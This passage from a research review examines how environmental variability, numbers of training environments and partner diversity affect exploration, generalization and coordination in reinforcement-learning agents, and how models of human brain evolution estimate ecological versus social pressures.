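Here σₚ describes how much environments differ between lifetimes, and σₗ describes how hard it is to learn about the current one. The expected total reward is

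−n + (T − n) × E[μ if the estimate is above 0, otherwise 0]

The first term is the average cost of the trials, since the risky arm usually pays less than the safe one. The second is what the agent gains later by using what it learned. If σₚ is 1, the risky arm is better in about 16% of lifetimes, and the formula gives these results:

| Lifetime (T) | Noise (σₗ) | Best number of trials (n) | Expected total reward |
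|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pulls | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 pulls | 1 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 100 pulls | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With 10 pulls, the agent has too little time to make up for the reward it loses during its trials. With more noise, it needs so many trials to learn anything useful that even a lifetime of 1,000 pulls is slightly too short to make them worthwhile. Always choosing the safe arm is then the best policy, although an agent that already knew μ could do better. These calculations assume that the agent decides on the number of trials beforehand. If it could stop after a few bad results, exploring would be worthwhile with somewhat shorter lifetimes or more noise.

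Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next, on many combinations of σₚ and σₗ. Training adjusted the networks' connections over thousands of lifetimes, but the connections stayed fixed during each lifetime, so a network could learn about its current bandit only by keeping track of past choices and rewards. The researchers measured exploration by counting how often the networks pulled the risky arm on bandits where that arm was always worse. As expected from the formula, some networks explored and then settled on an arm, while others never explored. Longer lifetimes made exploration worthwhile under more conditions.

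The boundary between these strategies was sharp. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks from different random starting points, with settings just on the side of the boundary where exploring was slightly better. Some networks learned to explore, while others never tried the risky arm. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted similar strategies. Experimenters should therefore plot every run, because near such a boundary the average may not match any of the agents. A small change in the environment can also produce a large change in strategy, which an experimenter who compares only two settings might mistake for a steady trend.

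#### Lifetimes and rewards in a small maze

The same pattern appeared in a maze of 6 by 6 cells with three invisible rewards. The smallest reward was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of five places, and the largest could be in any of 11. The agent returned to the start after collecting a reward and could go back for more. Agents with short lifetimes kept walking to the small reward. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the large one.

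Agents did worse when tested with more or less time than they had in training. Agents trained with different episode lengths should therefore be tested at several lengths, since a single length would favour one group.

Once agents with long lifetimes had found the large reward, they returned to it by a shorter path than the one they had first taken. When too little time remained to reach it again, they went for the small reward instead. Lange and Sprekeler take this as a sign that the agents had a model of their surroundings. That is plausible, but the networks also received a clock signal and could have learned a simple rule for the last few steps over a million training episodes.

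### Change during a lifetime

The bandit stayed the same throughout each lifetime, but in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023) evolved neural networks in environments that changed within a lifetime. Each food item was a mixture of ingredients, some nutritious and some poisonous. A network predicted the item's value and then received the true value plus noise. The ingredients' values switched between two sets at random times.

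Evolution set the network's learning rate, or how much each experience changed its connections. Every network began life with the average of the two sets of values, so a network that never learned had a reasonable fallback. Three features of the environment affected the evolved rate:

- A larger difference between the two sets of values led to faster learning.
- Noisier feedback led to slower learning, and to none at all when the sets were also fairly similar.
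- More frequent switching led to faster learning up to a point, after which the rate declined and eventually reached zero.

When switches are rare, a network can learn slowly and accurately. When they are very frequent, the values change again before the network has learned them, so it does better by staying near the average. Very slow and very fast change can therefore both produce agents that hardly learn. An experiment needs at least three rates of change, because one with only two settings, "constant" and "changing", could miss the effect entirely.

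In a second experiment, Giannakakis and colleagues connected the network to a moving agent that foraged for 5,000 steps. The network's learning rate again rose with the difference between the sets and fell with more frequent switching, but this time there was no clear rise at low frequencies. The researchers suggest that the moving agents encountered food too few times, and perhaps lived too briefly, for that rise to appear. The number of meals between changes is therefore probably a better measure of the pace of change than the number of time steps.

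The moving agents also show that looking at only part of a network can be misleading. Some learned the food values with the wrong sign, so good food registered as bad. They still foraged as well as the others because the part of the network that controlled movement had evolved to reverse the signal.

#### Variety in space and change over generations

Flexibility can be useful even if nothing changes over time. In *Plasticity and Evolvability Under Environmental Variability*, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2022) evolved simple organisms in environments with up to 100 habitats. Each organism had three numeric traits: the conditions it preferred, the range it could tolerate, and its mutation rate. In a constant climate with a single habitat, the range shrank to almost nothing, because the model penalized tolerance. The range stayed wide when there were many poor habitats and organisms competed only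 with others in the same habitat, since a tolerant organism could reproduce in several habitats.

When the climate varied in cycles, populations survived small swings at any speed, but medium swings only if they were slow. Large, rapid swings drove them extinct. Populations that survived large, slow swings kept both a wide tolerance and a high mutation rate, so they adapted both as individuals and as a lineage. However, the organisms had no behaviour, so their tolerance could represent either learning or a physical trait such as a thicker coat.

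### The number of environments

A sweep over the number of training levels can distinguish memorized solutions from a general skill. The experimenter trains separate agents on, say, 10, 1,000 and 100,000 levels from the same generator, for the same total number of steps. She then tests each agent on its own training levels and on a common set of held-out levels. The results might look like this imaginary example:

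| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on held-out levels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 15% | The agent memorized solutions |
| 1,000 | 85% | 40% | It learned some general skill |
| 100,000 | 78% | 76% | Nearly all its skill carries over |

A small gap between the two scores shows that the skill works on new levels of the same kind. It doesn't show that the agent plans, because a simple rule such as following the left wall can also work on new levels. Larger levels, or levels from a different generator, are a harder test.

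Researchers need to define "environment" before they count environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean collecting more experience on a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, or building new worlds with different rules. A hundred mazes with the same moves and goals differ much less from each other than a hundred games with different rules.

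#### Sweeps with language-model agents

Several recent studies have trained language models to operate software tools in many environments. *Agent-World* (2026) built 1,978 environments, each a database with tools for reading and changing it. Models trained in them did better on three sets of tool-use tests than models trained with earlier methods of this kind. That comparison doesn't show how much the number of environments mattered, because the methods also differ in how they build environments and tasks. *EnvFactory* (2026) varied the number directly by repeating the same training with 50, 75 and 85 environments. Going from 50 to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85, perhaps because the later additions had tools or tasks similar to those already there.

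*EnvFactory* used 85 environments with 2,575 training tasks, or about 30 each. If a smaller set of environments also contains fewer tasks, agents have less material to learn from as well as less variety. The experimenter can keep the amount of material equal by giving every condition the same number of different tasks.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) used environments that can each generate an unlimited number of problems of one kind, such as sorting numbers, solving Sudoku or finding integrals. It set aside 50 environments for testing, with 50 problems from each, and trained language models on up to 256 others. Models trained on more environments consistently did better on the held-out ones. Testing on new kinds of problem is more demanding than testing on new levels of a familiar game, because it requires skills that carry over from one kind of problem to another.

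In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues continued training a model that had already learned from a large set of reasoning problems. Training it on 400 environments raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training raised the score by only 0.49 points, even with more than three times as much computing, so more training alone doesn't explain the larger gain. But the new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

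These sweeps are good evidence that more training environments can broaden a language model's skills. They are weaker evidence about where those skills come from, because the models had already learned from a lot of text, including many explanations of how to solve problems. A network trained from scratch on the same environments might produce a very different curve. The scores also don't show whether the extra environments led models to plan or gave them a larger stock of useful routines.

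### How these experiments go wrong

#### More levels may also be harder levels

If an experimenter starts with ten simple mazes and then adds larger ones, she varies the size of the levels as well as their number. Generating levels at random reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a small set may happen to contain no hard levels. She should therefore draw several sets for each number of levels. She can also run the same search program on every level and compare the lengths of the shortest solutions. If the solutions are longer in the sets with more levels, the conditions differ in difficulty.

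Another check is to vary the number and difficulty of levels independently, by training agents on few easy, many easy, few hard or many hard levels. The held-out set should contain both easy and hard levels. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) ran a similar test on language-model agents, measuring how well training at one difficulty carried over to another within the same environment.

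Adaptive difficulty causes a different problem because it makes the environment respond to the agent, much as a co-adapting opponent would. Zeng and colleagues started each environment with its easiest problems and added harder ones whenever the model solved at least 90% of those at the current upper limit. *Agent-World* generated new tasks aimed at the agent's weaknesses. Both methods help agents learn, but using them in the solitary condition of a factorial experiment would introduce the responsiveness that condition was meant to exclude. One solution is to record the difficulty schedule from another agent's run and replay it.

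#### An unlearnable environment selects for nothing

If an environment is so hard or so erratic that no change to the agent improves its results, training stalls, as it does against an opponent that wins every game. Zeng and colleagues tracked a warning sign of this, the share of problems on which repeated attempts received different rewards. When that share is near zero, training has almost stopped, so an agent's failure to plan by the end of training would not be evidence about the value of planning.

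Agents that learned not to explore may at first look like agents that learned nothing, because both ignore new information. In the bandit task, however, a network that has learned not to explore picks the safe arm every time and earns as much as the best policy can, while one that has learned nothing picks more or less at random and earns less. In digital evolution, extinction or fitness that never rises above its starting level may mean that the population has failed to adapt.

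Removing impossible tasks helps, but a filter can also remove solvable ones. *Agent-World* kept a task only if a test agent succeeded in at least two of five attempts. If the test agent can't plan, this filter may remove the tasks that require planning, so an experiment on planning should use a planning algorithm to decide which tasks are solvable.

#### A shortcut may remove the need to plan

In open terrain, prey could follow the walls and survive about as often as prey that planned. Fixed start and goal positions, which Mugan and MacIver used throughout, make it easier for a trained network to memorize a route. Obstacles can also let prey survive without any skill. The researchers excluded 19 of 1,000 predator starting positions because the predator got stuck behind obstacles.

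To find shortcuts before training, the experimenter can run three simple controllers on the held-out levels. One follows fixed routes, one reacts to what it sees without looking ahead, and one plans. These are imaginary survival rates in two environments:

| Controller | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed route | 55% | 30% |
| Reaction only | 70% | 45% |
| Planning | 72% | 75% |

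Planning scores only 2 percentage points higher than reacting in environment A, so training there does little to encourage it. In environment B the difference is 30 points. If agents trained in B still score about 45%, they have probably not learned to plan well enough to benefit from it. If they score well above that, either they plan or they have found a better reactive rule than the experimenter did. Moving an obstacle or the goal halfway through a trial can help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that relies on a memorized route will often keep following it after it stops working.

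## Comparing varied environments with varied partners

Hubinger and colleagues' model of learned optimizers treats new partners and new mazes alike. Several groups have since trained agents with varied levels, varied partners or both. These groups measured how well the agents handled new levels and new partners, but not whether the agents searched.

### Cross-play testing

An agent that does well with its training partner may fail with other partners. Experimenters test for this with cross-play, in which they train several teams separately, from different random starting points, and then mix their members.

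*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game to show the problem. Two agents, red and blue, start on opposite sides of a grid and score only when they stand on different green cells, one at the top and one at the bottom. Suppose one team learns that red goes up and blue goes down, and a second team learns the reverse.

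| | Blue from team 1 | Blue from team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red from team 1 | Different cells, both score | Both go up, neither scores |
| Red from team 2 | Both go down, neither scores | Different cells, both score |

Each team plays perfectly by itself, but mixed teams score nothing. The gap between these scores shows how much a team's success depends on a convention outsiders don't share.

A high cross-play score doesn't prove that agents can adapt, because all the teams may have happened to learn the same convention. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired their agents with agents trained using other methods.

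### Levels and population size in four games

The earliest of these studies varied both factors, but one at a time. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used four games in which players' interests align to different degrees:

- **Overcooked:** two cooks share the reward for every soup they deliver.
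- **Traffic Navigation:** eight players each try to reach their own goals without colliding.
- **HarvestPatch:** six players pick apples, which never grow back in a patch that the players have stripped bare.
- **Capture the Flag:** two teams of two compete.

In the first set of experiments, a single agent trained in self-play on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels. Each setting had ten runs (nine in Capture the Flag), and agents were tested on 100 held-out levels. In the second set, populations of one, two, four or eight agents (also 16 in Capture the Flag) learned together on one level. Each population size had five runs (20 in Overcooked), and agents were tested in cross-play on the training level.

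| Game | Held-out levels: score after training on 1 level → 10,000 levels | Training level: cross-play score with 1 agent → 8 agents |
|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 97 → 113 | 192 → 184 (no detectable difference) |
| Traffic Navigation | 6 → 59 | 57 → 59 (no detectable difference) |
| Overcooked | 0.4 → 274 | 200 → 303 |
| Capture the Flag | 3 → 151 | Rating of 751 → 1,123 |

Training on more levels improved performance on new levels in every game. In Overcooked, an agent trained in one kitchen was useless in any other, even with a copy of itself as its partner. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 1,000 levels. As performance on new levels improved, the score on the training levels fell from 360 to 284.

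More partners helped in only two of the games. In Overcooked, the average score rose most when the population grew from one agent to two, and scores for populations of two and eight did not differ significantly (p = 0.49). The ratings in Capture the Flag use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 372 points means winning about 90% of matches. As in Chen and colleagues' comparison, each agent trained for the same number of steps, so larger populations used more computing in total.

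Results in Overcooked also show why cross-play matters. Agents trained only with copies of themselves scored about 360 with those copies on their single training level, but about 200 in cross-play. The two figures come from different sets of runs, so the gap is approximate.

In HarvestPatch cross-play, agents earned the most when they had trained on one level and then joined groups that had trained on 10,000, and the least in the reverse case. Perhaps the groups with more varied training let more apples grow back, and the newcomers ate them. In a game of mixed interests, a high individual score may reflect the restraint of others, so experimenters should also report the whole group's score.

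#### Expected action variation

A larger population doesn't guarantee more varied partners, because all its members may learn to behave alike. McKee and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called expected action variation. They put two agents in the same state and compare how often each one chooses each action:

D = ½ Σ |p₁(a) − p₂(a)|

where p₁(a) and p₂(a) are the probabilities that the first and second agents choose action a, and the sum runs over all actions. D is 0 if the agents choose each action equally often and 1 if they have no action in common. Expected action variation is the average of D over many states and over all pairs of agents in the population. Here is an imaginary example with two agents and three states:

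| State | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple ahead | Forward 100% | Forward 100% | 0 |
| Player ahead | Forward 80%, left 20% | Forward 30%, left 70% | 0.5 |
| Fork in the path | Left 100% | Right 100% | 1 |

The average is 0.5. McKee and colleagues describe expected action variation as the probability that two randomly chosen agents act differently in the same state. This description is exact only if each agent always takes the same action in a given state. If two agents each choose left or right by coin toss, they act differently half the time, but their expected action variation is 0.

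Expected action variation rose with population size in all four games. With eight agents, it reached 0.18 in Traffic Navigation, 0.44 in Capture the Flag, 0.49 in HarvestPatch and 0.54 in Overcooked. Partners in HarvestPatch were therefore nearly as varied as partners in Overcooked, but only the agents in Overcooked benefited. Varied partners may help only if an agent's best response depends on which partner it meets. Expected action variation doesn't measure that dependence, so an experimenter should also report how much partners affect the score, using a measure such as Chen and colleagues' Level of Influence.

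#### Were the factors crossed?

The performance experiments covered three of the four conditions in a factorial design. They never combined many levels with many agents, so the interaction between the two factors cannot be calculated. The sizes of the separate effects cannot be compared either, because one set of experiments tested agents on held-out levels and the other tested them on the training level.

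A few populations had both kinds of variety. McKee and colleagues trained groups of four on 1,000 levels of HarvestPatch, but reported only expected action variation. It was 0.30, or 0.37 when the four agents had different built-in preferences about how to share rewards. Groups of four trained on a single level reached 0.36. Varied levels may therefore make agents slightly more alike, though the 0.30 and 0.36 come from different samples of states.

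### One partner in many kitchens

Jha and colleagues asked which kind of variety better prepares an agent for a new partner. They wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens, and compared these ways of training:

| Method | Kitchens | Partner during training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | One | A copy that learns along with the agent |
| Fictitious co-play (FCP) | One | Many frozen agents, saved at different stages of their own training |
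| E3T | One | A copy whose behaviour includes random moves |
| Cross-environment cooperation | Billions possible | A copy that learns along with the agent |

E3T also trains an extra network to predict what other agents will do. Each method had 3 billion training steps and six random starting points.

The small game with two green cells varied the starting and goal positions instead of the kitchens. An ideal agent would take three steps to reach its cell, losing 1 point for each, and then gain 2 points for each of the remaining 97 steps, for a total of 191 points out of a possible 200, or 0.955. Agents trained on varied positions averaged 0.931 with partners from other runs, although they had never seen the test layout. They scored better than FCP agents, which had trained on that layout with many partners.

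Agents with varied positions still scored highest after each of two changes to the game, but the scores fell. When agents could see only the 3-by-3 area around them, those with varied positions scored 0.74, compared with 0.61 for FCP and 0.03 for self-play. With four successful conventions instead of two, the scores were 0.40, 0.25 and 0.08, respectively. Varied positions therefore didn't fully solve the problem of working with an unfamiliar partner.

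The Overcooked tests used five standard kitchens and 100 newly generated ones. The agents trained on many kitchens had encountered none of these in training, while the other agents had trained on one of the standard five. The agents trained on many kitchens still had the highest average cross-play score on the standard kitchens. On the 100 new ones, FCP and E3T agents scored zero.

Jha and colleagues also recruited 80 people, 40 for each of two standard kitchens, to play with the agents. Agents trained on many kitchens outscored FCP agents but scored lower than E3T agents, which had trained in the kitchens used for the test. Familiarity with the kitchen doesn't fully explain E3T's lead, because agents that trained on many kitchens and then for 100 million more steps in the test kitchen also scored lower.

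The participants nevertheless preferred the agents trained in many kitchens, rating them more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. These agents also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that readily gives way to a person who plays badly can lower the team's score. Anyone judging such a study should therefore decide beforehand whether the score or the rating is the main outcome.

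#### What each comparison isolates

The cleanest comparison is between self-play in one kitchen and self-play in many, because only the number of kitchens differs. The result shows that varied surroundings help an agent work with new partners.

The comparison between self-play and FCP in one kitchen changes two things at once. FCP agents train with more partners, but those partners are also frozen, whereas a self-play partner keeps learning. Comparing agents trained with one frozen partner to agents trained with many would isolate the effect of the number of partners. McKee and colleagues avoided this problem in their population experiments because all the agents kept learning, whatever the size of the population.

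Jha and colleagues put most emphasis on comparing training in many kitchens with one partner against training in one kitchen with many partners, which changes both factors in opposite directions. This comparison is useful for judging which of the two training methods works better for 3 billion steps, but it can't be used to rank the two kinds of variety, because billions of possible kitchens aren't comparable with a limited set of partners.

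The zero scores in new kitchens are even weaker evidence about partners. McKee and colleagues' single-kitchen agents also scored almost nothing in new kitchens, although they played with copies of themselves. An agent that can't cook in an unfamiliar kitchen will score zero with any partner, and training with varied partners can't be expected to teach it the layout.

None of the agents trained alone. The agents trained in many kitchens always had a partner that adapted to them, so their success may depend on having both varied kitchens and a responsive partner. Training an agent alone in many kitchens, with obstacles in place of the partner, would show what the varied kitchens contribute on their own.

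Finally, the experiment measured coordination, which may not require planning. In the small game, an agent could do well by watching its partner's first move and heading for the other cell. That rule works for any partner and any position of the cells, while a convention like "red goes up" works only if everyone has learned it. Varied positions may favour the general rule because they stop fixed routes from working. Agents did need some memory, because networks that carried no information between steps never achieved a positive score in 300 million steps of the small game. But remembering what a partner has just done requires much less than planning, which involves comparing possible futures.

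### Both kinds of variety at once

A fourth group, with many kitchens and many partners, would show whether varied partners help when the kitchens also vary. Suppose that, in new kitchens with new partners, both single-kitchen groups score 0 and the group with many kitchens and one partner scores 50. If the fourth group also scores 50, varied partners add no benefit beyond that of varied kitchens. If it scores 80, they add 30 points, but only when the kitchens vary. If it scores 30, varied partners have either done harm or made the task too hard to learn in the time available.

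The first attempt gave a result of the last kind. In an appendix, Jha and colleagues trained E3T agents in many kitchens, with the partner's random moves supplying the variety in partners. These agents averaged 28 points on the five standard kitchens, while agents trained in many kitchens with an ordinary self-play partner averaged 131. The E3T agents' reward during training was also only about half as high. Jha and colleagues think the combination needs larger networks and more training. If so, the agents lacked capacity or training time, and the result doesn't show whether partner variety helps. Random moves are also a poor substitute for different strategies, because an agent can't learn to predict them.

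Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried again with a population of partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained partners through self-play in many kitchens and saved six of them at early, middle and late stages of training, which gave 18 frozen partners. They then trained a new agent with these partners, also in many kitchens.

Another experiment used a simpler foraging task, in which two agents must meet at one of two goals, and tested all four combinations of fixed or varied goal locations and one or many partners. At new locations with new partners, the two groups trained with fixed locations failed. The group trained with varied locations and one partner scored about half as much as the group trained with both kinds of variety. If failure counts as roughly 0 and the highest score as 100, the interaction between location variety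 and partner variety is about 100 − 50 − 0 + 0 = 50 points.

Part of that interaction may come from the test. Agents that can't find the new goals can't show whether varied partners taught them anything. All four groups should therefore take four tests, one for each combination of familiar or new surroundings and familiar or new partners. Zhang and colleagues did this, and their agents trained in varied locations with one partner did well in new locations with that partner but worse with a new one. Varied surroundings evidently don't always keep partners from relying on private conventions.

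The combined agents also did best in Overcooked, both in cross-play and with 73 human participants, who played in the same two kitchens as in Jha and colleagues' study. However, the comparison did not include E3T, which had scored highest with people in that study.

These results don't isolate the effect of partner variety, because the combined agents also differed in other ways from the agents trained with many kitchens and one partner. The combined agents' networks had an extra part that learned to predict the next state of the game, and removing it clearly lowered their cross-play scores. Their partners were frozen instead of learning, and training those partners first took additional computing. A cleaner experiment would give every group the same prediction task and compare training with one frozen partner to training with 18.

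The prediction task also complicates the evidence about what the agents learned. A linear probe could classify the combined agents' partners as coming from an early, middle or late stage of training, based on the agents' internal activity, and it became more accurate as the game went on. The same kind of probe could not do this for agents trained with many kitchens and one partner. In one state, the combined agents also chose a different cooking pot depending on how well trained their partner was. They may have learned to recognise weak partners because they had met some, or because the extra task required them to predict their partner's moves. They could also have learned to choose a different pot for a weak partner without comparing the consequences.

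#### When changing the kitchen changes the partner

An experimenter who varies only the kitchen layout may still vary the partner's behaviour, because a partner takes different routes when the walls move. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this connection deliberately in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. They created virtual versions of an environment by blocking some of its states, which exposed agents to a wide range of imperfect partners. They report better coordination with new partners, including people.

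This connection complicates a factorial experiment, because some of the apparent benefit of varied kitchens could come from the partner's more varied behaviour. To check, the experimenter can save partners from each condition and compare their choices in the same set of states. Zhang and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in the five standard kitchens, using a measure related to expected action variation. Partners from many kitchens scored 0.299 on average and FCP partners from single kitchens scored 0.309, so variety in the kitchens had not made the population much more or less varied overall. In one kitchen, however, the figures were 0.245 and 0.384, so the average can hide large differences.

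### Choosing levels and opponents together

In competitive games, the difficulty of a level can depend on the opponent. An empty room is dangerous against an opponent that attacks head-on, while winding corridors may favour one that hides. In *MAESTRO*, Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a training program should therefore choose levels and opponents as pairs.

Their method relies on regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own score on a given level against a given opponent. High regret means that the agent still has a lot to learn there. They illustrate the problem with a table of regrets:

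| Opponent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A program that chooses the level and the opponent separately picks level 3 and opponent C, because they have the highest average regret. The regret for that pair is 0.4. A program that compares pairs finds level 1 with opponent A, where the regret is 0.6. Choosing separately can miss the highest pair only when the two factors interact, meaning that regret isn't simply one number for the level plus another for the opponent.

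MAESTRO keeps frozen copies of the agent from earlier in training and a separate list of high-regret levels for each. It favours the copies whose lists contain the levels with the highest regret. The best achievable score is unknown in practice, so MAESTRO estimates regret from the games played so far.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested the method in a laser-tag game on a grid, with ten runs, and a car-racing game, with five. They compared it with six alternatives, which combined two ways of choosing levels with three ways of choosing opponents:

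- **Levels:** at random, or from a stored list of high-regret levels.
- **Opponents:** the current copy of the agent, all earlier copies equally often, or mainly the earlier copies that were hardest to beat.

MAESTRO agents did best in both games when they played on levels designed by people against agents trained with the other methods. The researchers also measured a trained agent's regret on 16 random levels against each stored opponent. Choosing the level and the opponent separately again missed the pair with the highest regret.

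All seven methods varied both levels and opponents, so the experiment compares ways of choosing them and doesn't measure how much either kind of variety contributes. A further test comes closer to measuring this. MAESTRO agents beat specialists that had trained only on the test level for the same number of updates, although the MAESTRO agents had never seen that level. McKee and colleagues found something similar in Capture the Flag, where agents trained on 10,000 levels had a rating of 1,124 on the single-level agents' own level, compared with 604 for the single-level agents. In that game, a single large level with few rewards may be a poor place to learn even the basics.

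The levels that MAESTRO chose in laser tag also changed with the opponents. At first it favoured larger grids with more walls, which are harder to navigate. Once stronger opponents had joined the stored copies, it moved to smaller grids, where the players met sooner and more often. Because the levels and opponents changed together, an experimenter who saw only the agent's final skill might mistakenly credit just one of them.

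Choosing levels this way has worked less well in a cooperative game. Jha and colleagues report that when Ruhdorfer and colleagues tried it in Overcooked in 2024, the agents did poorly with new partners on levels they hadn't trained on. The program that generated the levels could produce kitchens that no team could solve, so a better version of the method might still work.

MAESTRO adapts its levels to the agent, so in a factorial experiment the experimenter should replay a sequence from another agent's run, keeping each level with its original opponent. In a control condition, she can shuffle the opponents among the levels. Both conditions then contain the same levels and opponents, so any difference in the agents' skill must come from how levels and opponents were paired.

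## Estimating the shares of both pressures from models of brain growth

In the experiments described so far, researchers change a pressure and record what evolves or what training produces. Some biologists instead work backward from observed brain size. They write a model in which ecological and social pressure both act on one brain that takes a lot of energy, run it with many mixes of the two pressures, and look for the mix that produces brains of the observed size, which gives them a percentage for each pressure.

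### A brain with an energy budget

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, did this for humans and their extinct relatives. Their model follows a female from birth and divides her body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. It works as follows:

1. Her energy budget is K × e × M^β, where M is her body mass, K and β are constants, and e is her efficiency at obtaining energy, between 0 and 1.
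2. Maintaining her existing tissue uses part of the budget. The rest pays for growth, and her genes set how much of it goes to each tissue at each age.
3. Her brain spends some of its energy on learning and remembering skills. In adulthood, her skill levels off at an amount proportional to her brain mass.
4. Skill raises her efficiency e, so a brain can earn back the energy it uses.
5. Her fertility depends on how much reproductive tissue she has.

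To find the growth schedule that selection would favour, González-Forero and Gardner started with a population that shared one schedule and calculated the best schedule for a rare mutant in it. They then gave the mutant's schedule to everyone and repeated the calculation until no mutant could do better.

Each female gets her energy by meeting four kinds of challenge:

| Challenge | Who acts | Against what | Share that best fits humans |
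|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | One individual | Nature | 60% |
| Cooperative | A pair | Nature | 30% |
| Competition between individuals | One individual | Another individual | 0% |
| Competition between groups | A pair | Another pair | 10% |

The proportion of challenges she wins is

Success = c / (c + d)

where c is her competence, alone or with a partner, and d is the difficulty. Against nature, d is fixed. Against other people, d is the competence of the opponents, which evolves. Young females who fail also get some energy from their mothers, which the examples below leave out.

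### What the percentages mean

The best-fitting mix gives an adult brain of 1.28 kg, compared with an observed average of about 1.31 kg in women. It also roughly matches the timing of childhood and adolescence, but fits brain growth in early childhood less well.

The percentages describe which challenges people faced, so "30% cooperation" doesn't mean that cooperation produced 30% of the brain. With all other settings the same, ecological challenges alone produced brains and bodies of about Neanderthal size. The social challenges in the human mix therefore made the brain smaller.

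Cooperation shrinks the brain because partners can rely on each other's skill. In the version of the model that best fits humans, a pair's combined skill is the geometric mean of the partners' skills, √(xy). If both have a skill of 4, their combined skill is also 4, so they do as well as either would alone. If one of them raises her skill to 5, the combined skill rises only to √20, or about 4.5. She alone spends energy on the improvement but gets about half the benefit, so selection favours a brain that uses less energy. Mutualism also held back complexity in the digital-evolution experiment by Kelley and colleagues, but it did so by penalising change.

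In competition, two equally skilled rivals each win half the time, however skilled they are, so if everyone's brain grows, everyone has a larger brain to feed but nobody gets more energy. *Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018), a commentary published alongside the paper, likewise points out that rivals can match any gain in skill, whereas nature doesn't evolve in response. In the model, frequent competition could therefore lead females to stop investing in brain and body growth and reproduce early instead.

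### The shape of the skill curve

González-Forero and Gardner modeled how skill x becomes competence with either a power function, x^γ, or an exponential function, e^(γx), where γ sets how effective skill is. Competition between individuals made brains larger with the exponential function and smaller with the power function.

The reason may lie in the success formula. When two rivals are equally skilled, a small increase in one rival's skill raises her success at a rate of γ/4 with the exponential formula, whatever their current skill. With the power formula, the rate is γ/(4x), where x is their current skill, so the incentive to improve weakens as rivals become more skilled. Whether rivalry favours large brains therefore depends on a curve that few data exist to check. McElreath says the model needs more measurements of how fast people's skills increase with age.

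Human-sized brains and bodies appeared only with the exponential formula, in which young people keep gaining a lot from further learning. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may make this possible, because a child who can learn from a whole community doesn't quickly run out of useful things to learn. If so, part of the effect counted as ecological in the model depends on other people. The model has no explicit social learning, so it can't test this suggestion, and McElreath calls any connection with the cultural hypothesis speculative.

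### Whether selection acted on brain size

The 2018 model calculates only the endpoint of evolution. In 2024, González-Forero published a version that also calculates the path to it. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) compares that version's results with fossils. The human path takes about 250 steps, or 2.8 million years if each step takes 11,500 years, and roughly follows the fossil record. The paths for other species fit worse. In the model, Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* reach their final brain size too early, within about 1.1 million years, and the brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 g and nearly 1,000 g before settling at the right size. Abrupt changes in the model's settings may have caused some of these errors.

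The new version also changes the explanation by distinguishing direct selection, which acts on traits that themselves affect survival or fertility, from total selection, which includes effects through other traits. Survival in the model is constant and fertility depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, so direct selection acts on follicle number and never on brain size. Larger brains evolve because, under certain conditions, mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles. A more demanding environment and better returns from learning create this link by changing how the body develops. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the human brain a by-product of selection for fertility, at least in the model.

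This conclusion follows from how the model defines survival and fertility, and the paper acknowledges that it may seem trivial in hindsight. For example, a larger brain cannot help its owner escape a predator, because no trait in the model affects survival. Calling the brain a "by-product" does not mean that it is useless, since it still obtains the energy needed for growth. Total selection favoured larger brains early on. Late in the human path, it slightly favoured smaller ones, but they did not evolve because genes in the model control how energy is divided, not brain size itself.

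A reward that depended only on results would also not select directly for planning in an artificial agent. An experimenter can still test whether a pressure increases planning.

The later version reuses the shares estimated in 2018, so it doesn't confirm them independently. It does show that the outcome depends on the starting point, since brains collapsed instead of growing when the ancestors had small bodies.

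### Collective action as the driver

Gavrilets reached a more favourable result for social pressure with a different model. His groups contain several members who each decide how much effort to put into a shared task. What evolves, besides effort, is collaborative ability, α. If n members each make an effort x, the group's efficiency is

X = n^α × x

Eight members who each make an effort of 1 achieve 1.5 if α is 0.2, 8 if α is 1, and 12 if α is 1.2. Each unit of ability (α) above a baseline reduces an individual's fitness by a proportion s.

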